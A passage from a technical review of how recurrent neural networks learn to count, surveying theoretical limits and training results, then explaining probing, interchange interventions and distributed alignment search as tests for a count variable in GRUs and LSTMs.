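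The other option is to use several units. Weiss and colleagues mention a unit that divides its value by a constant at each token. The GRU's update can't multiply the value back up in the same way, so the network needs a second unit to count the *b*'s. This is essentially the Up-Up program, except that the numbers shrink instead of growing.

Several units could also hold a number in binary, with positive activity for 1 and negative activity for 0. Weiss and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network, an older design without gates, can't run a binary counter of three or more digits both up and down. In this design, replacing an "up" token with a "down" token changes the total input to each unit by a fixed amount, whatever the state. From 001, going up gives 010 and going down gives 000, so the "up" token must give the middle unit more input than the "down" token does. But from 011, going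 up gives 100 and going down gives 010, so the "up" token must give the same unit less input, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't extend to GRUs. In any design, though, if a digit never changed during training, a network learning a binary counter would have no examples of when to carry into that digit. It would fail in the same way as Marcus's network, which never learned to turn on its last digit.

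Weiss and colleagues concluded that, with finite precision, LSTMs and networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose activity can grow without bound, can count without limit, but GRUs can't. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that, with finite precision, GRUs and one-hidden-layer ReLU networks are only as powerful as finite automata. The disagreement is probably about what "finite precision" means. If each unit can take only finitely many values, every network, including an LSTM, is a finite automaton. The argument that LSTMs can count without limit requires a number that can keep growing in steps of the same size. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic comes close enough for most purposes, since it can add 1 exactly until the total reaches about 16.8 million.

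A GRU with 128 units could still count to 20, but the theory gives a reason to expect the steps in its count to be less equal in size than an LSTM's.

### Counting by oscillation

In the first detailed study of a learned counter, *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) found that it did not look like a counter. They trained 20 simple recurrent networks, each with two hidden units, to predict the next symbol in strings $a^n b^n$ with $n$ from 1 to 11. After two million training symbols, four of the networks were correct up to $n = 12$ and one was correct up to 18. Most of the others had only learned to predict that the current symbol would repeat.

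Both hidden units in the best network jumped back and forth, although Wiles and Elman had expected one to rise steadily with each *a*. While the *a*'s arrived, one unit swung around a resting value by smaller and smaller amounts. At the first *b*, it switched off and the other unit began to swing by larger and larger amounts, until the activity crossed a threshold and the network predicted the start of a new string. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

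Close to the resting values, the mathematics is simple. Let $d$ be the distance from the resting value, and suppose that each *a* multiplies it by $\lambda_a$ and each *b* by $\lambda_b$. (The first *b* also moves the activity near a second resting value, which this simplified version ignores.) After $n$ *a*'s and $m$ *b*'s,

$$d = \lambda_a^{\,n}\,\lambda_b^{\,m}\,d_0$$

If $\lambda_a \lambda_b = 1$, the distance returns to $d_0$ exactly when $m = n$. With factors of −0.8 and −1.25, for example, eight *a*'s shrink the distance to 17 per cent of its starting value, and eight *b*'s restore it. The minus signs make the activity switch sides at every step. In one trained network that Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe, the factors were −0.775 and −1.36, with a product of about 1.05.

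*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) compares four such networks and shows how much this match matters. In two of them, the activity swung from side to side, and they reached $n = 16$ and $n = 25$ after training on strings up to 11. Their growth factors were −1.455 and −1.536, close to the ideal −1.409 and −1.57. In the other two, the activity moved in one direction, as Wiles and Elman had originally expected, and these networks reached only 8 and 7. Their growth factors were 0.832 and 1.29, far from the 2.45 and 4.14 needed for a match. Four networks are too few to show that oscillation is generally better, but Wiles, Blair and Bodén also report that networks whose activity moved in one direction usually generalised less well.

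Whether this is a counter depends partly on the definition. Wiles and Elman wrote that nobody could read the exact count from the network's state, although during the *b*'s one could tell how many more to expect. In *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) later described the same kind of solution as "building counters in phase space", where phase space is the set of all states the hidden units can take. The later description seems more accurate, because the distance from the resting value depends on the count, even if it shrinks as the count rises. But the network holds that distance mostly in one unit during the *a*'s and in the other during the *b*'s. A count copied between the *a*'s and the *b*'s would probably be meaningless, so the solution would fail the test of interchangeable values.

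Oscillating counters are also fragile because each additional *a* leaves a smaller distance for the network to detect, and noise or rounding eventually hides it. Training is unstable too. Many swings fit only if one unit's factor is just short of −1 and the other's is just beyond it, so a slight change in the weights can turn shrinking swings into growing ones. Wiles, Blair and Bodén use this to explain why networks repeatedly found and lost the solution. After three million training symbols, none of Wiles and Elman's 20 networks was correct beyond 11. Adjusting the weights by hand extended the best solution to 85, which suggests that the network could represent much longer counts than training could reliably reach.

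### How far learned counters reach

Gers and Schmidhuber showed in 2001 that LSTMs could learn both $a^n b^n$ and $a^n b^n c^n$. The second language requires the network to match the number of *b*'s to the number of *a*'s, and then the number of *c*'s to the number of *b*'s. *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters* (Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber, 2002) replaced the usual training procedure with one based on the Kalman filter, a method for estimating unknown quantities from a stream of noisy measurements. With this procedure, an LSTM trained on strings with $n$ up to 10 could handle values up to 1,000 and more.

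Weiss and colleagues compared an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units and trained in the ordinary way. The table shows how far each network stayed correct, along with the earlier results.

| Source | Network | Training strings | Correct up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and Elman | Simple, 2 hidden units (best of 20) | $a^n b^n$, $n \le 11$ | 18 |
| Gers and colleagues | LSTM with Kalman filter | $a^n b^n c^n$, $n \le 10$ | 1,000 or more |
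| Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | $a^n b^n$, $n \le 100$ | 256 |
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU | $a^n b^n$, $n \le 100$ | 38 |
| Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | $a^n b^n c^n$, $n \le 50$ | 100 |
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU | $a^n b^n c^n$, $n \le 50$ | 8 at most |

The GRU failed within its training range. With more than 38 *a*'s, it began to accept strings with one *b* too many, and it also accepted nine *a*'s followed by ten *b*'s and twelve *c*'s. Plots of the LSTM's cell state showed individual units rising and falling in nearly straight lines, while the GRU's activity was much harder to interpret. The LSTM's count was still slightly wrong because its gates were not fully saturated. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a unit that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. The plots suggest that the LSTM uses those units to count, but establishing this requires causal tests.

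El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, looked more closely at how counters fail. They trained networks with a single recurrent unit on strings of up to 50 balanced brackets, where an opening bracket adds 1 to the count and a closing bracket subtracts 1. On strings of 52 to 100 brackets, the LSTMs were almost perfect, the GRUs got 92.5 per cent right, and the ReLU networks averaged 74 per cent. On strings of 1,000 brackets, every LSTM and GRU failed on every string. The LSTMs made their first mistake at bracket 917 on average, and the GRUs at bracket 473. One of the ten ReLU networks got a few of these strings right.

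When El-Naggar and colleagues gave the networks 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of the LSTMs reached zero shortly before the end, as a leaky counter would. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because their steps down were too large when the count was high. The same happens in the one-unit illustration above, where the first step down from 20 is more than four times the size of the last step up.

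ReLU networks are simple enough for an exact analysis. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, studied a single unit with the update

$$h_t = \max(0,\; s_t + U h_{t-1})$$

where $s_t$ is $a$ for an opening bracket and $b$ for a closing one. They proved that the unit counts correctly on strings of any length if and only if $a > 0$, $b = -a$ and $U = 1$. (The proof allows surplus closing brackets, which leave the count at 0.) The steps must be equal and opposite, and the unit must keep its old value exactly. When they set the weights by hand to meet these conditions, the network made no mistakes on strings of 1,000 brackets.

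None of the trained networks met the conditions exactly. Even networks that started from the correct weights moved away from them during training, and neither of the two usual loss functions was lowest at those weights. Training strings are probably too short for the loss to penalise small errors. Errors accumulate with length and grow with the count, which peaked at an average of 8.5 in the training strings and 56 in the strings of 1,000 brackets. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) reports the same gap in an even simpler linear network, which could count exactly but generally didn't learn to.

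Marcus asked whether a network's rule extends to new values, and the rules these counters learn do so to a degree. An LSTM that trains on $n$ up to 100 and works up to 256 has clearly learned more than a list of cases, but it has not learned to add exactly 1, and its first mistake is to be off by one.

### Counters from meta-learning

A network might also already have a counter from earlier training. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested this in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. In meta-learning, a network trains briefly on one small task after another, and an outer procedure adjusts its starting weights so that the next round of training goes better. McCoy and Griffiths had used this method in 2023 to help LSTMs learn artificial languages from few examples, and argued that it gave the networks a bias toward simple rules.

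Goodale and colleagues varied the languages used in meta-learning. Collections of 5,000 languages weighted towards simple rules worked no better than collections weighted towards complicated ones. A single language such as $a^n b^n c^n$, with its symbols reshuffled in every round, could help as much as 5,000 languages, even when the network then had to learn a different language. Single languages that a finite automaton can recognise gave little benefit. Goodale and colleagues concluded that training on the useful languages had given the LSTMs mechanisms, such as counters, that later training could reuse.

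As further evidence, Goodale and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRUs. The GRUs gained nothing from meta-learning, which the researchers explained by saying that GRUs can't acquire counters. That explanation is too strong. Weiss and colleagues showed that GRUs can't count indefinitely, but the main comparisons here used strings of length 10 or less, and even the ten-unit GRU in the earlier study matched *a*'s and *b*'s up to 38. Grant and colleagues' GRUs handled quantities up to 20. A GRU may learn a counter less easily, or learn one that is harder to reuse in a new task. Goodale and colleagues inferred the counters from how well the networks learned, and did not look for them in the hidden layers.

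## How do researchers find a variable inside a network and test it?

A network that counts correctly on long strings probably has something like a counter, but researchers can't tell from its performance which part of the hidden state holds the count. To find out, they look for patterns in the activity, then change the activity and see what the network does next.

### Reading the activity

As Huang and Chang's image model showed, a probe can read a count from activity that the network doesn't use. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network in which the reason is easy to see. The network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and has three hidden units:

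$$u_1 = x + y, \qquad u_2 = x + y + z, \qquad u_3 = z$$

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the answer comes entirely from $u_2$ and would be the same whatever number $u_1$ held. Yet a probe can read $x + y$ from $u_1$ without error, which on its own would suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

The same study found a similar gap in BERT, a language model the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location the researchers tried, but changing the activity had the expected effect on the answer at only a few of them.

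More powerful probes can make this worse. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cites a warning that a complex probe may infer features that the network doesn't use. For example, if a hidden state stored only a list of the tokens so far, a large enough probe could learn to count them, and it would be accurate even though the hidden state didn't store a count.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers can use it without first guessing what the network represents, and they usually plot the first two directions. For one GRU that Grant and colleagues trained on the Multi-Object task, the plot looks very much like the Up-Down program. The states step along a line as the D's arrive, jump sideways at the trigger, and move back along a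 parallel line during the response.

A plot like this is a good source of hypotheses, but PCA ranks directions by how much the activity varies along them, which may have little to do with how much the network relies on them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two independent yes-or-no properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. It reported both correctly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the simple property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the complicated one for about 5 per cent. A plot of the top components therefore showed the simple property clearly and the complicated one hardly at all. The difference in variance arose partly because the network had learned the simple property first.

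In a counting network, the phase could easily disappear from a plot in the same way, because it has only two possible values while the count has 21. Researchers could also mistake a direction with a lot of variance for an important one, when it may have no effect on the output, like $u_1$ in the adding network.

### Swapping activity between runs

An interchange intervention tests directly whether a network uses a piece of activity. The experimenter runs the network on one sequence, the target, and stops at some step. A separate run on another sequence, the source, supplies a replacement for part of the target's hidden state. The experimenter puts the replacement in and lets the target run continue. (Many researchers call this "activation patching".)

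The outcome is causal evidence because only the swapped value is changed. The weights, the rest of the hidden state and any later inputs are the same with and without the swap, and a trained network always computes the same predictions from the same state, so any difference in what it does next must come from the swap. The replacement is also a value that the network itself produced while processing a real input. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this restriction to distinguish interchange interventions from other ways of fixing a variable's value.

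The swap has to have the effect that a particular program predicts, because damage to almost any important part of a network would change its output. Geiger and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with another network that adds three numbers. Suppose it first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at location $L$, and then adds $z$. The target input is (1, 2, 3), with a total of 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the program, the swap replaces the stored sum of 3 with 9, and adding the target's $z$, which is 3, gives 12.

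If the network also answers 12 after the experimenter copies the activity at $L$, the hypothesis passes. Other answers would point to other explanations:

- An answer of 6 would mean that $L$ has no effect on the total.
- An answer of 15 would suggest that $L$ already holds the sum of all three numbers.
- An answer of 9 would suggest that $L$ holds only one of the numbers. This pair of inputs can't reveal which one, because 4 + 2 + 3, 1 + 5 + 3 and 1 + 2 + 6 all equal 9.

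Experimenters therefore use many pairs. Write $b$ for the target input and $s$ for the source input. Let $N^{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the network's output on $b$ after location $L$ receives its value from $s$, and let $P^{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the program's output after the same exchange of its variable $V$. The test is whether

$$N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) = P^{V \leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every $b$ and $s$. If this holds for all the program's variables, each with its own location, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts the results of interventions as well as ordinary runs. Trained networks rarely match a program perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the two sides agree.

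The general theory of causal abstraction came from work on causal models in the late 2010s by Chalupka, Rubenstein, Beckers, Halpern and others, and was not specifically about neural networks. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used interchange interventions on BERT before connecting them to this theory. They tested whether the model followed a simple program that stores the relation between two nouns, such as "pugs" and "dogs", and then reverses it if the sentence contains "not". After about 7 million swaps at one location, the largest group they found in which every swap matched the program had 98 of the 2,678 examples. They wrote that one possible reason for this result was that they had swapped whole vectors, which might be too coarse. The 2021 study added the formal theory but also swapped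 whole vectors.

### From units to directions

Swapping a GRU's entire hidden state is too coarse because it transfers the count, the phase and everything else, so the network continues from where the source run stopped. Swapping a few units is more selective, but a state with 128 units contains about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible groups of units, and if the code is distributed, there may be no group that holds only the count.

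*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to solve both problems. DAS changes the coordinates of the hidden state before the swap and back again afterwards. It learns the new coordinates by gradual adjustment, as in ordinary training, instead of trying every possibility.

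A hidden state with two units is enough to show how this works. Suppose that the network stores a count and a phase, and that the following matrix recovers them from the activities $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{count} \\ \text{phase} \end{pmatrix} = Q \begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The count is $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the phase is $(h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$, so each depends equally on both units. In the target run, the network is in the response phase with two responses left, so its count is 2 and its phase is 1. In the source run, it has received five D's and no trigger, so its count is 5 and its phase is 0. The table gives both states and the results of two swaps.

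| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Count | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.707 | 2.121 | 2 | 1 |
| Source | 3.536 | 3.536 | 5 | 0 |
| Target with the source's count | 2.828 | 4.243 | 5 | 1 |
| Target with the source's unit 1 | 3.536 | 2.121 | 4 | −1 |

Swapping the count changes both units but not the phase. The network should then produce five responses and then EOS, as it would after eight D's and three R's. Swapping unit 1 corrupts both variables. The count becomes 4, a value it had in neither run, and the phase becomes −1, which doesn't match any phase of the task.

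Unit 1 would still look like a counter in a plot. Its activity is $(\text{count} - \text{phase})/\sqrt{2}$, and since the phase only ever changes by 1, the activity closely follows the count. Something similar may explain why units 12 and 18 in Grant and colleagues' small LSTM tracked the count so well but transferred it so poorly.

For a state of any size, the swap is

$$h^{v} = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q h^{trg} + D\,Q h^{src}\big)$$

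The symbols have the following meanings:

- $h^{trg}$ and $h^{src}$ are the hidden states from the target and source runs, and $h^{v}$ is the state that replaces $h^{trg}$.
- $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space of hidden states without changing any lengths or angles. Its inverse $Q^{-1}$ is its transpose $Q^\top$, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged.
- $D$ is a matrix with ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The ones mark the block of new coordinates that should hold the chosen variable.
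- $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones all along its diagonal, so $I - D$ selects every coordinate outside the block.

Reading from the inside outwards, the formula changes both states to the new coordinates, takes the chosen block from the source and everything else from the target, and changes the result back to unit activities. Because $Q$ is orthogonal, it can also take the form

$$h^{v} = h^{trg} + Q^\top D\,Q\,(h^{src} - h^{trg})$$

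The matrix $Q^\top D\,Q$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace. In the example, the subspace is the single direction $(0.707, 0.707)$. The source's count is 3 higher than the target's, so the swap adds three times this direction, or $(2.121, 2.121)$, to the target's activities. Swapping a constituent in a tensor product also subtracts one component and adds another.

An orthogonal matrix can separate two variables only if the network stores them at right angles. Grant and colleagues also tried linear maps, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it.

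In the first test of DAS on a trained network, Geiger and colleagues used a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural program has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. DAS found directions for these variables with an IIA of up to 1.00. A search through groups of neighbouring units reached only 0.60, and the whole-unit solution closest to the DAS one reached 0.73. Guessing would give about 0.50. The DAS scores are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three attempts and come from the same interventions used to learn $Q$. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the network contained both variables, but not in any convenient group of units.

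### Running the search

To use DAS on a counting network, Grant and colleagues first choose a program and one of its variables, such as Count in the Up-Down program. They then draw a target sequence and a source sequence at random and choose a position in each, always at a D or an R. They run the program on each sequence up to the chosen position, which gives two values of Count. Then they replace the target's value with the source's and let the program continue. Its output is what the network should produce after the corresponding swap. Here are three examples from the Multi-Object task.

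| Source so far | Target so far | Count before and after swap | Target's original continuation | Continuation after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `BOS D1` | `BOS D3 D2` | 2 → 1 | `D2 D3 T R R R R EOS` | `D2 D3 T R R R EOS` |
| `BOS D2 D1 D1` | `BOS D2 T R` | 0 → 3 | `EOS` | `R R R EOS` |
| `BOS D2 D1 T R` | `BOS D1 D2 D1 T R` | 2 → 1 | `R R EOS` | `R EOS` |

In the first example, the network processes two more D's before it acts on the new count, so the test covers adding to the count as well as reading it. In the second, researchers copy the count from the demonstration phase of one sequence into the response phase of another. This works only if the network uses the same code for the count in both phases.

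When the target is still in the demonstration phase, the program can't determine how many more D's will arrive. Grant and colleagues draw that number at random, keeping the count at or below 20. The result is a sequence that could have occurred, though strictly speaking it is not a counterfactual version of the original sequence, which might have ended at a different point.

The network's weights stay frozen throughout the search, and only $Q$ changes. For each training example, the researchers perform the swap with the current $Q$, let the network predict the tokens in the new continuation, and adjust $Q$ to make the right ones more probable. The loss is the usual one for next-token prediction:

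$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j} \log p\big(c^{(k)}_j \mid h^{v,(k)},\, c^{(k)}_{<j}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of interventions, $h^{v,(k)}$ is the hidden state after the $k$-th swap, $c^{(k)}_j$ is the $j$-th token of the program's continuation, and $c^{(k)}_{<j}$ are the tokens before it. The inner sum covers only response-phase tokens, which the earlier part of the sequence fully determines. The search can only look for a subspace whose contents already affect the network's behaviour in the right way, because the weights are frozen and the network can't learn to count during the search.

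The software keeps $Q$ orthogonal by computing it as $e^A$, where $A$ is a matrix whose transpose is $-A$. The transpose of $Q$ is then $e^{-A}$, which is the inverse of $Q$. For a GRU with 128 units, $A$ has 8,128 independent entries. Grant and colleagues used 10,000 interventions to learn each $Q$, so a good score on those cases alone could partly reflect overfitting. They set aside another 1,000 for validation and testing, chose the version of $Q$ that did best in validation, and reported its IIA on held-out cases. An LSTM carries two state vectors, so they joined these into one before applying $Q$.

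DAS doesn't determine how large the block should be. A block that is too small may miss part of the count, while one that covers the whole state would also transfer the phase. According to their main text, Grant and colleagues tried 16 dimensions and half the state, and kept whichever did better. An appendix instead reports that they used half the state in every experiment, after an early search in which the size made little difference, but the results tables agree with the main text. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the directions. Researchers still use DAS to study large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to arithmetic in Llama. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to pronouns and notes that the standard version still requires a manual search over block sizes.

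Grant and colleagues count a swap as successful only if the network then gets every determined token right, including EOS, the same standard they apply to the task itself. A network with a 99 per cent chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, would get all of a sequence of ten R's and an EOS right only about 90 per cent of the time. An IIA of 0.90 can therefore mean that almost every individual prediction was correct.

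A very low IIA isn't necessarily evidence of a partial effect. When the source and target have the same count, the swap should change nothing, so a network that ignored it would pass. Given how Grant and colleagues draw their sequences and positions, the counts should match in about 8 per cent of pairs, so 0.08 is a more realistic baseline than zero.

There are also more general objections to DAS. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swaps often create hidden states unlike any the network produces by itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) questions whether a match between the network and a program means much if the map between them can take any form.

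A network could score perfectly for Count without running the Up-Down program. If it kept the Up-Up program's two counts and the block contained both, the swap would transfer them together, and the network would produce the number of responses that the Up-Down program predicts. Geiger and colleagues found a similar case in BERT. One block passed the test for a variable that recorded whether one word entailed another, but a second search within the block showed that it held the identities of the two words separately. To distinguish the two counting programs, Grant and colleagues run separate searches for Demo Count and Resp Count. A network that stores only the difference between the two counts should fail those tests.

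## Do trained recurrent networks contain a count variable?

Swapping experiments suggest that trained recurrent networks do contain a count variable, at least when the demonstration and response tokens differ. Grant and colleagues used orthogonal maps to look for the variables of both counting programs in networks with hidden states of 128 numbers. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each search.

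| Program | Variable | GRU, Multi-Object | GRU, Single-Object | LSTM, Multi-Object | LSTM, Single-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | Count | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| Up-Down | Phase | 0.937 | 0.889 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Up-Up | Demo Count | 0.481 | 0.606 | 0.542 | 0.409 |
| Up-Up | Resp Count | 0.417 | 0.477 | 0.537 | 0.439 |

In every column, the Up-Down variables score far higher than the Up-Up variables. LSTMs are close to perfect, while swaps of Count fail about one time in twenty in Multi-Object GRUs and one time in eleven in Single-Object GRUs. The gap between LSTMs and GRUs fits the theory that GRUs have more trouble keeping their steps equal, although Grant and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The Single-Object results show that a network can develop a count from only 16 different training sequences, few enough to memorise. Separate response tokens seem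 to matter more, since Count reached only 0.370 in GRUs trained on the Same-Object version.

A Phase swap can put a network into a state that it would normally reach only through the trigger. Suppose the target run has received `BOS D2` and the source run is in the response phase. After the swap, the count is still 1 but the phase is now 1, so the network should produce one R and then EOS, even though no trigger has arrived. Now suppose the target run has received `BOS D3 T R` and is about to stop, and the source run is in the demonstration phase. The swap should return the network to the demonstration phase with a count of 0. If it then receives one more D and a trigger, it should produce one R.

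In about half of the test pairs, both runs are in the same phase, so a Phase swap should change nothing. A network that ignored these swaps would score about 0.5. The Multi-Object GRUs scored 0.937, so they correctly handled at least 87 per cent of the swaps that did change the phase.

### Why the evidence favours Up-Down

A network with only Count and Phase would pass some of the tests for Demo Count and Resp Count, so scores of 0.4 to 0.6 on these variables don't by themselves show that the networks partly contain them. When both runs are in the demonstration phase, neither has any responses yet, so Demo Count equals Count and swapping either has the same effect. Resp Count is 0 in both runs, so swapping it should change nothing. The tests can distinguish the two programs only when at least one run has reached the response phase, because a network that stores only the difference between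 the two counts can't then recover either of them.

The way Grant and colleagues drew their test pairs puts both runs in the demonstration phase in about 30 per cent of the Demo Count tests and 27 per cent of the Resp Count tests. Coincidences, such as two runs with the same number of responses, raise the expected score for a network with only Count and Phase to about a third.

The measured scores are somewhat higher. Learning a fixed correction could raise them a little. For example, the search could learn to add 1 to the count when only the source run is in the response phase, which is correct whenever that run has had exactly one R. The networks may also retain some information about the original quantity, particularly the Single-Object GRUs, which score 0.606 for Demo Count. But none of the scores is close to what a network running the Up-Up program should achieve. This contrast depends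 on using orthogonal maps, since all four variables score above 0.9 with linear maps.

### Where the count is in the hidden state

Grant and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of a Multi-Object GRU for 15 trials of each quantity from 1 to 20, and the plot supports the same conclusion. The states move out and back along two parallel lines, and the jump at the trigger is at right angles to these lines, so an orthogonal map can separate the phase from the count.

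A network running the Up-Up program would represent each count along its own direction. The first R would start a movement in a new direction instead of reversing the old one. Trials with different quantities would end in different places because both counts would remain, whereas every trial in the Up-Down program ends with a count of 0.

The count is much harder to find in single units. In the LSTM with vectors of 20 numbers, copying the two units that closely tracked the count worked in only 39.9 per cent of trials. When Grant and colleagues fitted a linear map to this network and swapped one learned direction at a time, the IIA was 82.6 per cent for Count and 84.7 per cent for Phase. They projected the two directions back onto the units and found that many units contributed to both variables, which may be why copying two of them worked so poorly.

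The comparison slightly favours the direction, because the search optimised it for the test, while the researchers picked the units by eye. Another pair of units might have done better.

The network's count also departed slightly from the program. It moved along the learned direction in nearly equal steps with each D, but it took one more step at the trigger, as if another D had arrived. At the first R it jumped back two steps, to the correct value. Grant and colleagues never swapped states at the trigger, so this mismatch doesn't lower the IIA.

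Sometimes a few units do carry most of the information about a variable. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* that two units largely managed information about grammatical number over long distances. Other units, which tracked syntactic structure, partly controlled those two. Grammatical number in most languages is either singular or plural, which may be easier to keep in one unit than a count with 21 values. Whether a code is local or distributed depends on the network and the variable, so researchers have to test it each time.

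### Wider networks align better

Grant and colleagues also trained Multi-Object GRUs with hidden states of different sizes. Networks of many sizes could solve the task, but the IIA for Count tended to be higher in the larger ones. Two networks can therefore perform equally well even if one has a much cleaner count variable.

Grant and colleagues didn't test why, but they suggest that variables are more likely to be at right angles when there are more dimensions. Geometry makes this plausible. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in $n$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 20 dimensions, this is 0.22, or about 13 degrees from a right angle. With 128 dimensions, it is 0.09, or about 5 degrees. Trained directions aren't random, but there is less need for them to overlap when there are more dimensions.

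A separate study found a much stronger effect of width. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 kinds. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all learned the task, with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy. They then used a version of DAS to look for a separate subspace for the token at each position. Swapping these subspaces worked every time with 1,024 units, 91 per cent of the time with 512, 18 per cent of the time with 256, and hardly ever with fewer.

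The smallest networks stored the sequence differently, scaling each token's vector by a factor that depended on its position. Tokens at different positions therefore occupied the same directions at different magnitudes. An intervention that Csordás and colleagues designed for this code worked in 83 per cent of cases with 48 units and 87 per cent with 64. A low IIA in a narrow counting network could have a similar cause, because DAS with an orthogonal map looks for a variable in its own linear subspace and would miss a count stored in another form. The GRUs with 128 units in the repeat task also had no separate subspace for each token, although that width is ample for a count. Whether a network uses separate subspaces probably depends on its width relative to the amount of information the task requires.

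### The count appears as the network learns

A network might reach the Up-Down solution by first memorising a separate response for each kind of sequence and later combining these into one procedure, or by starting with a more complicated procedure and simplifying it. In either case, task accuracy should rise well before IIA, or IIA should keep climbing after accuracy has levelled off.

Grant and colleagues found neither pattern in the Multi-Object GRUs. Task accuracy and the IIA for Count rose above zero at about the same time in training, and also levelled off at about the same time. They take this as a sign that the networks are biased towards simple, shared solutions from early on. Saxe and colleagues had earlier shown mathematically that gradual training tends to favour solutions that reuse the same pathways, which would make the two phases more likely to share one count.

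The timing is good evidence that the network did not memorise for a long period and then reorganise. It is weaker evidence that the count caused the improvement, because the two scores are not independent. A swap succeeds only if the network then produces the right number of responses, so a network that can't yet do the task will fail most of the swap tests too.

In the 2024 conference paper, Grant and colleagues reported that the IIA rose slightly earlier than task accuracy in every network. They interpreted this as an early sign of a symbol-like solution. But their plot of the earlier rise covers only scores below 0.15, and the swap tests may have been easier than the task. A swap can leave the network with only one response to produce, while an ordinary trial may require 20. A network that had learned only small counts could therefore pass some swap tests before it could complete many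 trials.

### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 studies

The conference paper used GRUs with only 20 units and called the two programs "Stack" (Up-Down) and "Match" (Up-Up). In networks trained on the Multi-Object task, Grant and colleagues obtained scores of 0.94 for the Stack program's count and 0.91 for its phase, compared with 0.40 and 0.35 for the Match program's two counts. The main result of the 2025 study therefore replicates this finding in larger networks and extends it to LSTMs and the Single-Object task.

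The score of 0.94 is surprisingly high for such small networks, because wider GRUs aligned better in the 2025 study. The two papers may measure alignment differently. The conference paper defines its score only as accuracy on the program's predicted tokens, whereas the 2025 study counts a swap as a success only if every determined token is right.

Grant and colleagues' claims became more cautious over time. In the abstract of the 2024 workshop version, they wrote that "consistent, discrete representations of numbers" emerge in networks. In the conference abstract, they called them "symbol-like representations". By 2025 they were describing them as "graded, symbol-like number variables", partly because swaps failed more often with large numbers. In both 2024 abstracts, they also noted that the representations can keep changing after the network has solved the task. The 2025 training curves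 show relatively little change at that stage, possibly because the networks were larger.

Grant and colleagues have consistently presented the result as a proof of principle about learning. Some psychologists have argued that children need built-in counting principles, and others have asked whether exact numbers require number words. These networks developed a count without either. But their training was very unusual, consisting entirely of correct examples of one matching task. The result shows that a general learning procedure can be enough to produce a count under those conditions, and leaves open whether children or cultures acquire numbers this way.

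### Do separately trained networks share a code?

Two networks that each have a count may still represent it differently. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, tested this by swapping activity between networks. Each network gets its own map, which can rotate, reflect and uniformly rescale its hidden states. If network A is the target and network B is the source, the new state for A is

$$h_A^{v} = Q_A^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_A h_A^{trg} + D\,Q_B h_B^{src}\big)$$

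This is the DAS formula with the source state and its map taken from another network. The search trains both maps together on swaps from A to B, from B to A, and within each network, and the reported score is the lowest across directions.

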